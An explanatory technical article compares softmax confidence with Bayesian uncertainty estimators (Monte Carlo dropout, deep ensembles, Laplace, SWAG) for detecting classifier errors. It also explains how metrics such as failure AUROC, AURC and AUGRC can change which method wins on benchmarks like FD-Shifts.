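# Softmax Confidence Against Bayesian Uncertainty Estimators in Failure-Detection Benchmarks

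## What is failure detection, and which confidence scores are compared?

A neural classifier is a network that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a chest X-ray or a film review, to one class from a fixed list. Every classifier makes mistakes, and its output has the same form whether it is right or wrong. Failure detection means ranking the network's predictions by confidence so that the wrong ones rank low and a person or a second system can deal with them. The confidence score that takes the least computation is the probability the network gives to the class it picked. Researchers have spent about a decade developing more elaborate scores, many of which draw on Bayesian statistics, but several benchmarks have found that these often do no better than that probability.

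Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, represent the task as a pair of functions, a classifier $m$ and a confidence score $g$ that gives each input $x$ a number. The system returns the classifier's prediction if $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$ and withholds it otherwise. A prediction is a failure if the predicted class is wrong, whatever the cause, and a silent failure if the system also returns it.

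In medicine, the withheld cases go to a human expert. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) describes this arrangement and stresses that only the ordering of the scores affects how well it works. Halving both the scores and the threshold, for example, withholds the same scans. A score can therefore be badly wrong as a probability and still detect failures very well.

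Failure detection overlaps with out-of-distribution detection, the task of spotting inputs unlike the training data, but it aims to find the inputs a classifier gets wrong, including ordinary ones. A blurred photograph that the classifier gets right is not a failure, even though it is unusual.

### Logits, softmax and the first baseline

The last layer of a classifier produces one unnormalised number per class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

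$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax converts logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The largest of these, 0.67, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Because softmax exponentiates the logits, a modest change in one of them can change the MSP substantially. For example, raising the first logit from 2 to 3 increases the MSP to 0.84. Softmax also depends only on the differences between logits, so 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0, and softmax discards any information in their overall size.

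*Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loss with two images from CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified one image correctly with an MSP of 1.0. It misclassified the other with an MSP of 0.998 and ranked the true class 27th. A score computed from the raw logits separated the two clearly, at 32.49 against 14.08. The example is weaker evidence about failure detection than it looks, because it is a single chosen pair and the MSP still ranks the two images correctly, though narrowly.

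Distrust of softmax probabilities is much older. Gal and Ghahramani (2015) warned in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* that these probabilities are "often erroneously interpreted as model confidence". Their argument concerns inputs far from the training data. Training produces a single function that also gives values for those inputs, and softmax can turn such a value into a probability of 1 even though there was no training data nearby.

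A year later, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, accepted this criticism but showed that the MSP was still useful. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average MSP was 91%, far too high for images that contain no digit. They also measured how well the MSP separated correct predictions from wrong ones on ordinary test sets. They used the failure AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (random guessing gives 50%).

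| Task | Error rate | Mean MSP on wrong answers | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.69% | 86% | 97% |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 4.96% | 80% | 93% |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 20.7% | 66% | 87% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative (IMDB) | 11.9% | 74% | 82% |
| Parts of speech, newspaper text | 3.68% | 71% | 96% |
| Parts of speech, tweets | 12.59% | 69% | 89% |

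On MNIST, the network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 86%, so anyone who read the MSP as the probability of being correct would have trusted them. But the correct answers scored even higher, and ranking by MSP separated them from the wrong answers almost perfectly. The ranking worked least well on film reviews.

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the MSP as a baseline and beat it themselves on some tasks. They added a module that reconstructs the input and uses the result to judge whether the input is abnormal. On speech recordings with added noise or in a foreign language, this raised the average AUROC from 80% to 97%. Those experiments tested the detection of unfamiliar inputs, and the paper offers no alternative to the MSP for detecting errors on ordinary inputs. Even for unfamiliar inputs, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*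 (2021) still describes the MSP as "nontrivial to surpass".

### How the rival scores work

Ordinary training picks one setting of the network's weights, written $\theta$, although many other settings would fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$ about as well. A Bayesian treatment gives every setting a probability in the light of the data, the posterior $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$, and averages the predictions of all of them:

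$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\, d\theta$$

Nobody can compute this integral for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution and usually average over a few samples from it.

Monte Carlo dropout samples predictions using dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training to prevent overfitting. Engineers normally disable dropout once training ends. Gal and Ghahramani proved that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a related statistical model. Their method leaves dropout on at test time, runs the same input through the network $T$ times with different units switched off, and averages the outputs. It needs no retraining if the network already has dropout layers. Running the passes in parallel shortens the wait without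 reducing the total computation.

Deep ensembles estimate uncertainty without a Bayesian derivation. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016, *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*) train several networks, five by default, from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Each network sees the whole training set in its own shuffled order. In their experiments, results were worse when each network was trained on a random resample of the data, the classic way to make ensemble members differ. Such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

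The Laplace approximation starts from a network that somebody has already trained. It places a Gaussian distribution over the weights, centred on the trained values $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, and takes its spread from the curvature of the training loss $\mathcal{L}$:

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\theta_{\text{MAP}}, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\,\big|_{\theta_{\text{MAP}}}\right)^{-1}$$

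The Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply, because the data constrain the weights there, and wide where the loss is flat. The number of entries in the full curvature matrix is the square of the number of weights, which makes the matrix too large to be practical for a large network. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) therefore recommends applying the Laplace approximation only to the last layer, with a compressed matrix. A closed-form approximation then gives the averaged prediction without sampling.

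SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) also fits a Gaussian, but estimates it from the path the weights take during training. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) continue training a trained network at a high constant learning rate, so that the weights keep moving among good solutions instead of converging. The average of the visited weights becomes the centre of the Gaussian. Its covariance combines the variance of each weight with the last few deviations from the running average, which capture how weights vary together. At test time, the method draws complete sets of weights from this Gaussian and averages their predictions.

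A more direct approach is to learn the confidence score by training an output or a second network to predict whether the classifier is right. ConfidNet, for example, uses the classifier's internal features to estimate the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. These learned scores do not involve a distribution over weights.

The bill for each method falls in a different place.

| Score | Extra work before use | Extra work per prediction |
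|---|---|---|
| MSP | None | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None, if the network has dropout layers | One pass per sample; Jaeger and colleagues use 50 |
| Deep ensemble | A full training run for each added network | One pass per network |
| Laplace, last layer | A curvature fit after training | Negligible, as Daxberger and colleagues measured it |
| SWAG | Nearly double the training time | More than ten times a single network's time, with 30 samples |
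| Learned score | Training of the extra output or network | Usually a small addition to one pass |

Ensembles and SWAG also change the classifier, since averaging predictions may give a different class from the single network's. Comparing them with the single network therefore mixes two effects, better answers and better ranking of answers by confidence.

### Entropy, disagreement and two kinds of uncertainty

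When a method produces several probability vectors for one input, there is more than one way to combine them into one score. The easiest is to average the vectors and take the top probability, which is the MSP of the averaged prediction. The alternatives use entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats, with a maximum of about 1.10 for three classes.

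Suppose three dropout passes on one image give these outputs.

| | Class A | Class B | Class C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.802 |
| Pass 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.943 |
| Pass 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 |
| Average of the outputs | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.898 |

The prediction is class A, with a top probability of 0.6. The predictive entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged output, is 0.898. The expected entropy, which is the average of the three passes' entropies, is 0.881. The mutual information score is the difference between the two entropies, 0.017, which is tiny because the passes nearly agree.

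If the passes are instead (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.75, 0.15), the average is still (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), so the top probability and the predictive entropy don't change. But the expected entropy drops to 0.588 and the mutual information rises to 0.310, about eighteen times its earlier value. Each pass now gives one class a fairly high probability, but not always the same class. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses mutual information on galaxy images, calls this pattern "confident disagreement".

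The split is supposed to separate two sources of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, such as annotators disagreeing about the right label, and more training examples do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and shrinks as data accumulate. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a classifier trained on a hundred dogs and one cat. Its difficulty with cats is epistemic, and more pictures of cats would fix it. Among the entropy scores, expected entropy represents the aleatoric part, mutual information the epistemic part, and predictive entropy their sum.

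Mutual information, however, came into machine learning as a way to choose which unlabelled examples are worth paying someone to label (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011, *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*). Ignoring examples that are merely ambiguous makes sense there, because labelling them teaches the model little, but a failure detector needs to flag them. In the first set of passes, the mutual information is close to zero, yet if the probability of 0.6 is accurate, four in ten such predictions are wrong. A system that filtered on mutual information alone would accept them all.

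### Why Bayesian methods were expected to win

The theoretical case for Bayesian averaging is that a single network's maximum softmax probability (MSP) reflects only one function that fits the data. If other functions fit equally well but give different answers for a new input, its MSP doesn't capture this disagreement. Averaging the functions' predictions lowers the top probability where they disagree, which should be where mistakes occur.

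Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the effect with twelve progressively rotated images of a handwritten 1. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Over 100 dropout passes, the winning class's probability for the middle images varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1. Gal and Ghahramani suggested asking a person to label such images. The example is persuasive, but it covers only one artificially distorted digit and does not measure how many errors the method would catch.

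Later papers reported quantitative results, mostly for tasks other than failure detection. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, Maddox and colleagues, and Daxberger and colleagues all reported better probabilities or better recognition of unfamiliar inputs. The motive has changed little since then, and *laplax* (2025), a software package for the Laplace approximation, still lists overconfidence first among the problems that Bayesian modelling addresses.

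However, a method can greatly reduce overconfidence while barely improving the ranking. Daxberger and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from other datasets, where high confidence is never warranted. The plain network's average top probability on these images was 76.1%, and the more robust of their two Laplace variants cut it to 55.7%. Yet the AUROC for distinguishing these images from CIFAR-10 images rose only from 92.1% to 92.4%. A deep ensemble had a higher average top probability than the Laplace variant, at 65.4%, but also a higher AUROC, at 94.0%.

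Lakshminarayanan and colleagues pointed out that the quality of Bayesian uncertainty depends on how crude the approximation is and on whether the assumptions made about the weights before training are sensible. Even an exact Bayesian average, they noted, is not guaranteed to be reliable when the test data differ from the training data. Bernhardt and colleagues surveyed the field in 2022 and found that only a few studies had checked whether any of these methods help detect mistakes on ordinary inputs, which make up most of what a deployed classifier receives.

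## How is a failure detector scored, and can the metric change the winner?

Two benchmarks can test the same confidence scores on the same images and still have different winners because they use different metrics. Some metrics measure only how well a score ranks wrong predictions below right ones, while others also take into account how many predictions are wrong. The difference matters most for methods such as Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, which change the classifier's predictions as well as its confidence.

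### Ranking metrics

Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a confidence score that never varies gets 0.5, however accurate the classifier is.

The false positive rate at a fixed true positive rate describes a single threshold instead of the whole ranking. Bernhardt and colleagues treat "correctly classified" as the positive class, so the true positive rate is the share of correct predictions that the system accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of errors that it accepts. They fix the true positive rate at 80%, which means that a fifth of the correct predictions go to a human unnecessarily.

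### Risk and coverage

A second family of metrics comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the fraction of predictions the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those. With $\ell_i = 1$ for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one,

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau], \qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\, \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]}$$

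Lowering the threshold $\tau$ raises coverage towards 1, and plotting risk against coverage as $\tau$ falls gives the risk-coverage curve. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) shows such a curve for a small network on CIFAR-10. The network misclassifies about 5% of all the images, but only about 0.5% of the 80% in which it is most confident.

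AURC, the area under this curve, reduces it to one number, and lower is better. If no two predictions have the same confidence, AURC is the average of the selective risks over all $N$ possible coverages:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident predictions}}{k}$$

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes mistakes, because accepting every prediction includes accepting the wrong ones. Excess AURC (E-AURC) therefore subtracts the AURC that the same predictions would have if every error ranked below every correct answer.

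The last metric in this family is the largest coverage that meets an accuracy target. If a hospital requires 95% accuracy on the scans it doesn't send to a doctor, the metric is the largest share of scans it can automate.

### Ten predictions, two winners

Suppose two models each make ten predictions, ranked from most to least confident. Model A is wrong at ranks 7 and 9, and model B is wrong at ranks 7, 8, 9 and 10.

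| Predictions accepted | Errors, A | Selective risk, A | Errors, B | Selective risk, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.143 | 1 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.125 | 2 | 0.250 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.222 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.200 | 4 | 0.400 |

Model A has eight correct predictions and two wrong ones, which makes 16 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. The error at rank 7 outranks two correct predictions and the error at rank 9 outranks one, so 13 of the 16 pairs are in the right order and the failure AUROC is 0.81. Model B's errors all rank below its correct predictions, so its failure AUROC is 1. AURC is the average of ten selective risks, six of which are zero for both models.

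| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.80 | 0.60 | A |
| Failure AUROC | 0.81 | 1.00 | B |
| Share of errors accepted, with at least 80% of correct predictions accepted | 0.50 | 0 | B |
| AURC | 0.069 | 0.113 | A |
| E-AURC | 0.038 | 0 | B |
| Largest coverage at 80% accuracy | 1.00 | 0.70 | A |

A is the better complete system because its selective risk is equal to or lower than B's at every coverage. B's failure AUROC is perfect only because its extra errors are easy to detect. If both models rank the same ten inputs in the same order, B differs from A only in getting the inputs at ranks 8 and 10 wrong.

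### Should accuracy count?

Jaeger and colleagues reject failure AUROC as the main metric because a method that changes the classifier's answers also changes which errors there are to detect. A method that makes the classifier worse can therefore score higher if the errors it adds are easy to catch. Reporting accuracy alongside failure AUROC would reveal the damage, but someone would still have to decide how to weight the two. They recommend AURC because it combines both without a hand-picked weight, and they found that ranking by AURC instead of failure AUROC reverses the order of ConfidNet and Monte Carlo dropout on two datasets.

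Bernhardt and colleagues worry about the opposite error. An ensemble's extra accuracy lowers its risk-coverage curve even if the ensemble is no better at detecting its own mistakes, and a reader could mistake this for a better confidence score. So they use failure AUROC and the false positive rate, and report accuracy separately.

Galil and colleagues left accuracy out for a similar reason. They compared 523 image classifiers of very different accuracy, and AURC would have mostly reflected which ones made fewer mistakes. They illustrate the problem with two hypothetical models that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. One is right 95% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.95. The other is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong, so an investor who acts only on its 0.6 predictions never loses.

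| Metric | 95% accurate, constant confidence | 40% accurate, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.096 | 0.54 |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Failure AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Coverage at an accuracy target above 95% (higher is better) | 0 | 0.4 |

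The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score both measure how close the stated probabilities are to the true labels, and expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The first four metrics all point to the model that can't tell its good predictions from its bad ones. (The AURC of 0.12 appears to be a slip. For a perfect ranking at 40% accuracy, the area is $0.6 + 0.4\ln 0.4$, or about 0.23, so the true gap is wider.)

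The example assumes an investor who can decline most trades. The 40% model has the lower selective risk only up to a coverage of about 42%, and beyond that the 95% model is better by a growing margin. A clinic that has to process nine scans in ten would do better with the 95% model. Galil and colleagues accept that the metric has to fit the task, and cite a weather forecaster who must always answer and so needs accurate probabilities more than a good ranking.

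They also give a real case in which the model with better AURC can't reach an accuracy that a user might need. The image classifier EfficientNet-V2-XL has better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, a vision transformer, but it doesn't exceed 95% accuracy at any coverage. The transformer exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%.

E-AURC still depends on accuracy, even though it subtracts the best area possible for a given accuracy. Galil and colleagues show this with two models that give every prediction the same confidence, one 20% accurate and the other 80% accurate. A pure ranking metric should score them equally, since neither ranks its predictions, but the first has an E-AURC of 0.318 and the second 0.178.

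AURC suits a choice between complete systems, where an ensemble's higher accuracy should count in its favor. Failure AUROC is better for comparing how well different scores find the errors of a single fixed classifier. Comparing dropout or ensembles with the MSP requires both metrics, along with each method's accuracy.

### When only one side trains with dropout

If two methods start from differently trained networks, no metric can make the comparison fair. Monte Carlo dropout needs a network trained with dropout, whereas the MSP works with any network. If the MSP comes from a network trained without dropout, the gap between the two scores reflects both sampling at test time and the effect of dropout on training.

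Bernhardt and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons, including one by Maddox and colleagues, took the softmax baseline from a network trained without dropout. They trained all their own models with dropout and switched it on at test time only for the Monte Carlo score. Jaeger and colleagues used performance on validation data to choose whether to train the baseline's network with dropout. For the MSP with convolutional networks, they chose training without dropout on three of six datasets: CIFAR-100, iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras) and BREEDS (photographs grouped into 13 broad classes).

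Their CIFAR-100 accuracy figures show how much this choice can matter. The network trained without dropout, which was the baseline selected through validation, was 75.1% accurate. Networks trained with dropout were 73.3% accurate in an ordinary single pass and 75.5% when averaged over 50 random passes. Averaging therefore gained 2.2 percentage points over a single pass through the same kind of network, but only 0.4 points over the selected baseline.

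Both designs are defensible. Training everything with dropout isolates the value of sampling, but it can put the MSP at a disadvantage by making it use a worse network. Choosing by validation is closer to what an engineer would do, but if Monte Carlo dropout then wins, either the sampling or the training could be the reason.

### The flaw in AURC and a proposed repair

Three of the four researchers who had recommended AURC later co-wrote a critique of it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that selective risk is the right metric for a system that already has a threshold, for instance to tell a patient how often accepted diagnoses are wrong. They consider it a mistake to average selective risk over all thresholds, as AURC does, because selective risk is divided by the number of accepted predictions.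 At low coverage that number is small, so one very confident error can dominate AURC.

They replace it with the generalized risk, which divides by all predictions, accepted or not:

$$\text{generalized risk}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i\, \mathbb{1}[g(x_i) \ge \tau]$$

This is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted, in other words the rate of silent failures. The area under its curve, AUGRC, averages that rate over all coverages. It runs from 0 to 0.5, and lower is better. For a classifier with accuracy $a$, it has a simple form:

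$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC}_f)\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term measures the effect of imperfect ranking, and the second is the part that no confidence score can remove. In the ten-prediction example, model A has an AUGRC of 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05, and model B has 0 + 0.08 = 0.08. A still wins because B makes many more errors, despite ranking its predictions perfectly.

AURC and AUGRC weight errors differently by rank. An error at rank $r$ adds $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=r}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$ to AURC, which rises steeply towards the top of the ranking. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) uses a finite-sample version of AUGRC in which the same error adds $(N - r + \tfrac12)/N^2$, which rises linearly. With 1,000 predictions, AURC weights an error at the very top about eleven times as heavily as one in the middle, while AUGRC weights it twice as heavily.

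As a result, AURC can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse. Traub and colleagues demonstrate this with 20 made-up predictions, but ten are enough:

| Model | Errors at ranks | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1 and 10 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.303 | 0.100 |
| D | 5 and 6 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.149 | 0.100 |
| E | 4, 5 and 6 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.259 | 0.165 |

Models C and D have the same accuracy and failure AUROC, but C's AURC is twice D's because of a single error at rank 1. Model E has lower accuracy and failure AUROC than C, yet its AURC is better (lower).

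Traub and colleagues found the same thing in real data. On CIFAR-10, they compared the entropy of Monte Carlo dropout's averaged prediction with DeepGamblers, a method that trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking, but a worse AURC because of a few very confident errors out of 446. Among the images behind both methods' most confident errors, they found ambiguous pictures and wrong labels. In such cases, AURC partly measures labelling mistakes in the test set.

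The steep weighting may not always be a flaw. If a system accepts only the most confident tenth of its cases, high-confidence errors matter, and a threshold can't catch them. But it would be more direct to measure the area under the curve only over the coverages such a system would use, and both Traub and colleagues and Galil and colleagues suggest restricted areas of this kind.

AUGRC also depends on accuracy, so it doesn't suit those who want accuracy left out. At 95% accuracy and a failure AUROC of 0.93, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC as much as raising failure AUROC by about 2.4 points. Bernhardt and colleagues' ensemble raised accuracy from 90.2% to 92.1% on a set of abdominal CT images. If failure AUROC had stayed at an illustrative 0.90, that gain would have cut AUGRC by about a quarter. When two scores belong to the same classifier, accuracy is fixed, so AUGRC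 and failure AUROC always rank them in the same order. AURC can rank them differently, as models C and D show.

### Do the rankings change?

Traub and colleagues recomputed the results of Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark, with small additions, under both metrics. On five of the six ordinary test sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which of the 13 methods made the top three. To check that this wasn't noise, they ranked the methods on 500 random resamples of each test set, and the rankings were stable under both metrics. This rules out luck in the choice of test images as the main cause, but it doesn't measure how much the rankings would vary if the networks were retrained.

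The clearest change in the comparison between the MSP and dropout is on the original BREEDS test set. The MSP rises from sixth place under AURC to fourth under AUGRC, while the MSP of the dropout average falls from third to seventh. The metric therefore changes the winner, but the two AUGRCs, 0.00686 and 0.00689, differ by less than half a percent and come from only two training runs, so the result is best read as a tie. On the other five test sets, the two scores come in the same order under both metrics.

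The metric can also affect a comparison before testing, because researchers use it to choose training settings. For the predictive entropy of a single network on CIFAR-100, the settings selected by validation AURC included dropout, but those selected by validation AUGRC did not.

### Estimating the metrics from a finite test set

Two papers that report AURC may have computed different quantities. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) takes the plain average of selective risks, which gives the 0.069 and 0.113 in the ten-prediction example. Jaeger and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which would give 0.059 and 0.093. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) also uses straight lines, but divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which starts at $1/n$ rather than zero. It also notes that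 pooling predictions from several trained models before computing AURC can give an appreciably different value from averaging each model's AURC. These differences matter little within a paper that treats all methods alike, but they make values from different papers hard to compare.

Ties cause more trouble, because softmax often rounds many confident predictions to exactly 1. Jaeger and colleagues found that one widely used program put tied predictions in an arbitrary order, which added noise. Another let the risk drop to zero beyond the last distinct confidence value, which favored methods that gave their top score to many predictions. Kuboyama avoids the first problem by averaging over all possible orders within a tie. He also shows that two reasonable ways of computing AUGRC can disagree about the winner. One gives 0.05 and 0.08 for models A and B, and the other gives 0.06 and 0.10. The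 two versions differ by the error rate divided by $2n$, so with thousands of test images the choice matters only when methods score almost the same.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, studied how close an AURC measured on $n$ examples comes to the population value. They rewrote the population AURC as an error rate that weights each error by $-\ln(1 - G)$, where $G$ is the share of predictions with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1 but grow without limit as $G$ approaches 1. The usual estimate is slightly biased but converges to the true value at a rate of $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$. Its weights are least certain for the most confident predictions, which also have the largest weights.

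They then split test sets of images and product reviews into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared the results with the AURC of the full test set. The usual estimate of AURC approached the full-set value as batches grew. SELE, a simpler score that other researchers had proposed as a substitute, stayed too low, and doubling it generally made it too high. A benchmark with a test set of a few hundred scans can use AURC, but small differences between methods there are weak evidence that one is better.

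Kuboyama asks how many labels someone has to read before the AUGRC winner on a given test set is certain. If all the candidates make the same predictions, their accuracies are equal whatever the labels are, but their AUGRCs can differ because the scores rank the same errors differently. In ten tests with pretrained image classifiers, finding the exact winner among several confidence scores took between 68% and 91% of 10,000 labels. Accepting any confidence score with an AUGRC within 0.0005 of the best reduced this to between 50% and 67%. Labelling a small sample of a test set is therefore a poor way to pick a confidence score if the candidates are close.

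Coverage at an accuracy target has a different weakness. Reading it directly from a test set assumes that the best threshold is known, but in practice finding that threshold requires the test labels. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which tests selective prediction for identifying molecules, sets the threshold in advance with an algorithm called SGR (selection with guaranteed risk). The user chooses a maximum error rate $r^*$ and a tolerated probability $\delta$ of exceeding it, and SGR searches for the threshold with the greatest coverage that meets both limits. The evaluation then reports coverage on held-out data and checks whether the error rate stayed below $r^*$. Jaeger and colleagues tried the same algorithm with ConfidNet on CIFAR-100. The limits held on ordinary test images but began to fail on corrupted ones.

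## Do dropout sampling and ensembles find more errors than softmax confidence?

On test data that resemble the training data, averaging the predictions of several networks or dropout passes often gives a slightly better failure detector than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of one network. Where the gains are largest, they come mostly from the averaged prediction being right more often. Scores that measure disagreement among the outputs, a more distinctively Bayesian approach, generally do worse than the highest averaged probability. The common summary that nothing beats softmax somewhat overstates the benchmark results.

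### Fifty dropout passes against one ordinary pass

Jaeger and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, a benchmark they call FD-Shifts, though it doesn't include deep ensembles. It covers six image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, iWildCam, BREEDS, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CAMELYON (microscope images of lymph-node tissue, some of it cancerous). The ordinary test sets contain between 7,154 and 32,560 images. For each dataset, the team trained a convolutional network and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ran most experiments five times, but they ran the convolutional networks ten times on CAMELYON, where results varied a lot from run to run, and only twice on BREEDS.

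The paper's main finding is that none of the methods it took from the literature beats the MSP across a realistic range of failures. But its "softmax baselines" include both the MSP from a single ordinary pass and the top probability after averaging 50 dropout passes, which is Monte Carlo dropout. With the convolutional networks, the dropout average has a lower (better) AURC than the single-pass MSP on all six ordinary test sets.

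| Dataset | AURC × 1,000, MSP | AURC × 1,000, dropout average | AURC × 1,000, mutual information | Accuracy (%), single pass / dropout | Failure AUROC (%), MSP / dropout average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 52.6 | 53.5 | 76.2 / 77.4 | 89.1 / 90.2 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 7.79 | 8.19 | 92.7 / 92.4 | 93.8 / 94.3 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 6.93 | 7.40 | 94.0 / 95.2 | 89.2 / 90.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 76.9 | 75.1 / 75.5 | 87.4 / 87.5 |
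| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.71 | 94.3 / 94.5 | 93.7 / 94.1 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.75 | 4.91 | 96.1 / 96.1 | 92.9 / 93.0 |

The reduction in AURC ranges from 2% on SVHN to 31% on CAMELYON, the dataset with the most variable results. The published table gives no standard deviations, so we can't tell from it whether the SVHN difference would appear again in another five runs. But the dropout average did better in all six comparisons, which would happen only about once in 64 times if the two scores were equally good.

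Most of the dropout average's improvement in AUGRC on iWildCam and CAMELYON comes from higher accuracy rather than better error detection. AUGRC depends only on accuracy and failure AUROC, so the two effects can be separated. On iWildCam, the figures above give an AUGRC of 0.0481 for the MSP and 0.0427 for the dropout average. If accuracy had risen but failure AUROC had stayed at 89.1%, AUGRC would have been 0.0446, so accuracy accounts for roughly two-thirds of the gain. The same calculation for CAMELYON gives about three-quarters. On BREEDS, the dropout average is slightly less accurate than the single network, and its better ranking only offsets the lower accuracy.

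The dropout average improves the ranking on all six datasets, but by at most 1.4 percentage points of failure AUROC, and by only 0.1 on two of them. That is a small gain for fifty passes per image, though an engineer with computing time to spare would still be right to choose the dropout average.

On iWildCam, BREEDS and CIFAR-100, the MSP's network had no dropout, so part of the difference could come from training. On the other three datasets, sampling is the likely cause of the improvement. On CIFAR-100, the MSP has an AURC of 70.2 for a network trained without dropout and 77.4 for one apparently trained with it (all AURCs here are multiplied by 1,000). Averaging 50 passes through the second network lowers its AURC to 67.0, so most of the gain from sampling on this dataset recovers what dropout training lost.

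### Disagreement is a worse guide than the average

Mutual information uses the same 50 passes as the dropout average, so any difference between the two columns comes from how the outputs are combined. It is worse at detecting errors than the dropout average on all six datasets, and worse than single-pass MSP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

Expected entropy, which is supposed to capture ambiguity in the data, beats mutual information on five of the six. This fits the idea that most errors on ordinary test data come from ambiguous images, since mutual information is designed to exclude ambiguity. By the same theory, mutual information should do better on images from new classes, but Jaeger and colleagues found that it didn't. They concluded that the scores don't separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice. With the convolutional networks, the top probability of the averaged prediction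 also did at least as well as either entropy computed from the same passes on every ordinary test set.

The largest raw logit, which keeps the overall size that softmax discards, did not beat the MSP on these test sets either. It did worse on five datasets and equally well on CAMELYON.

### The vision transformer and a rounding error

With the vision transformer, the dropout average again has the lower AURC on five of the six datasets. This time the gains come from ranking predictions better by confidence, because averaging never makes the transformer more accurate.

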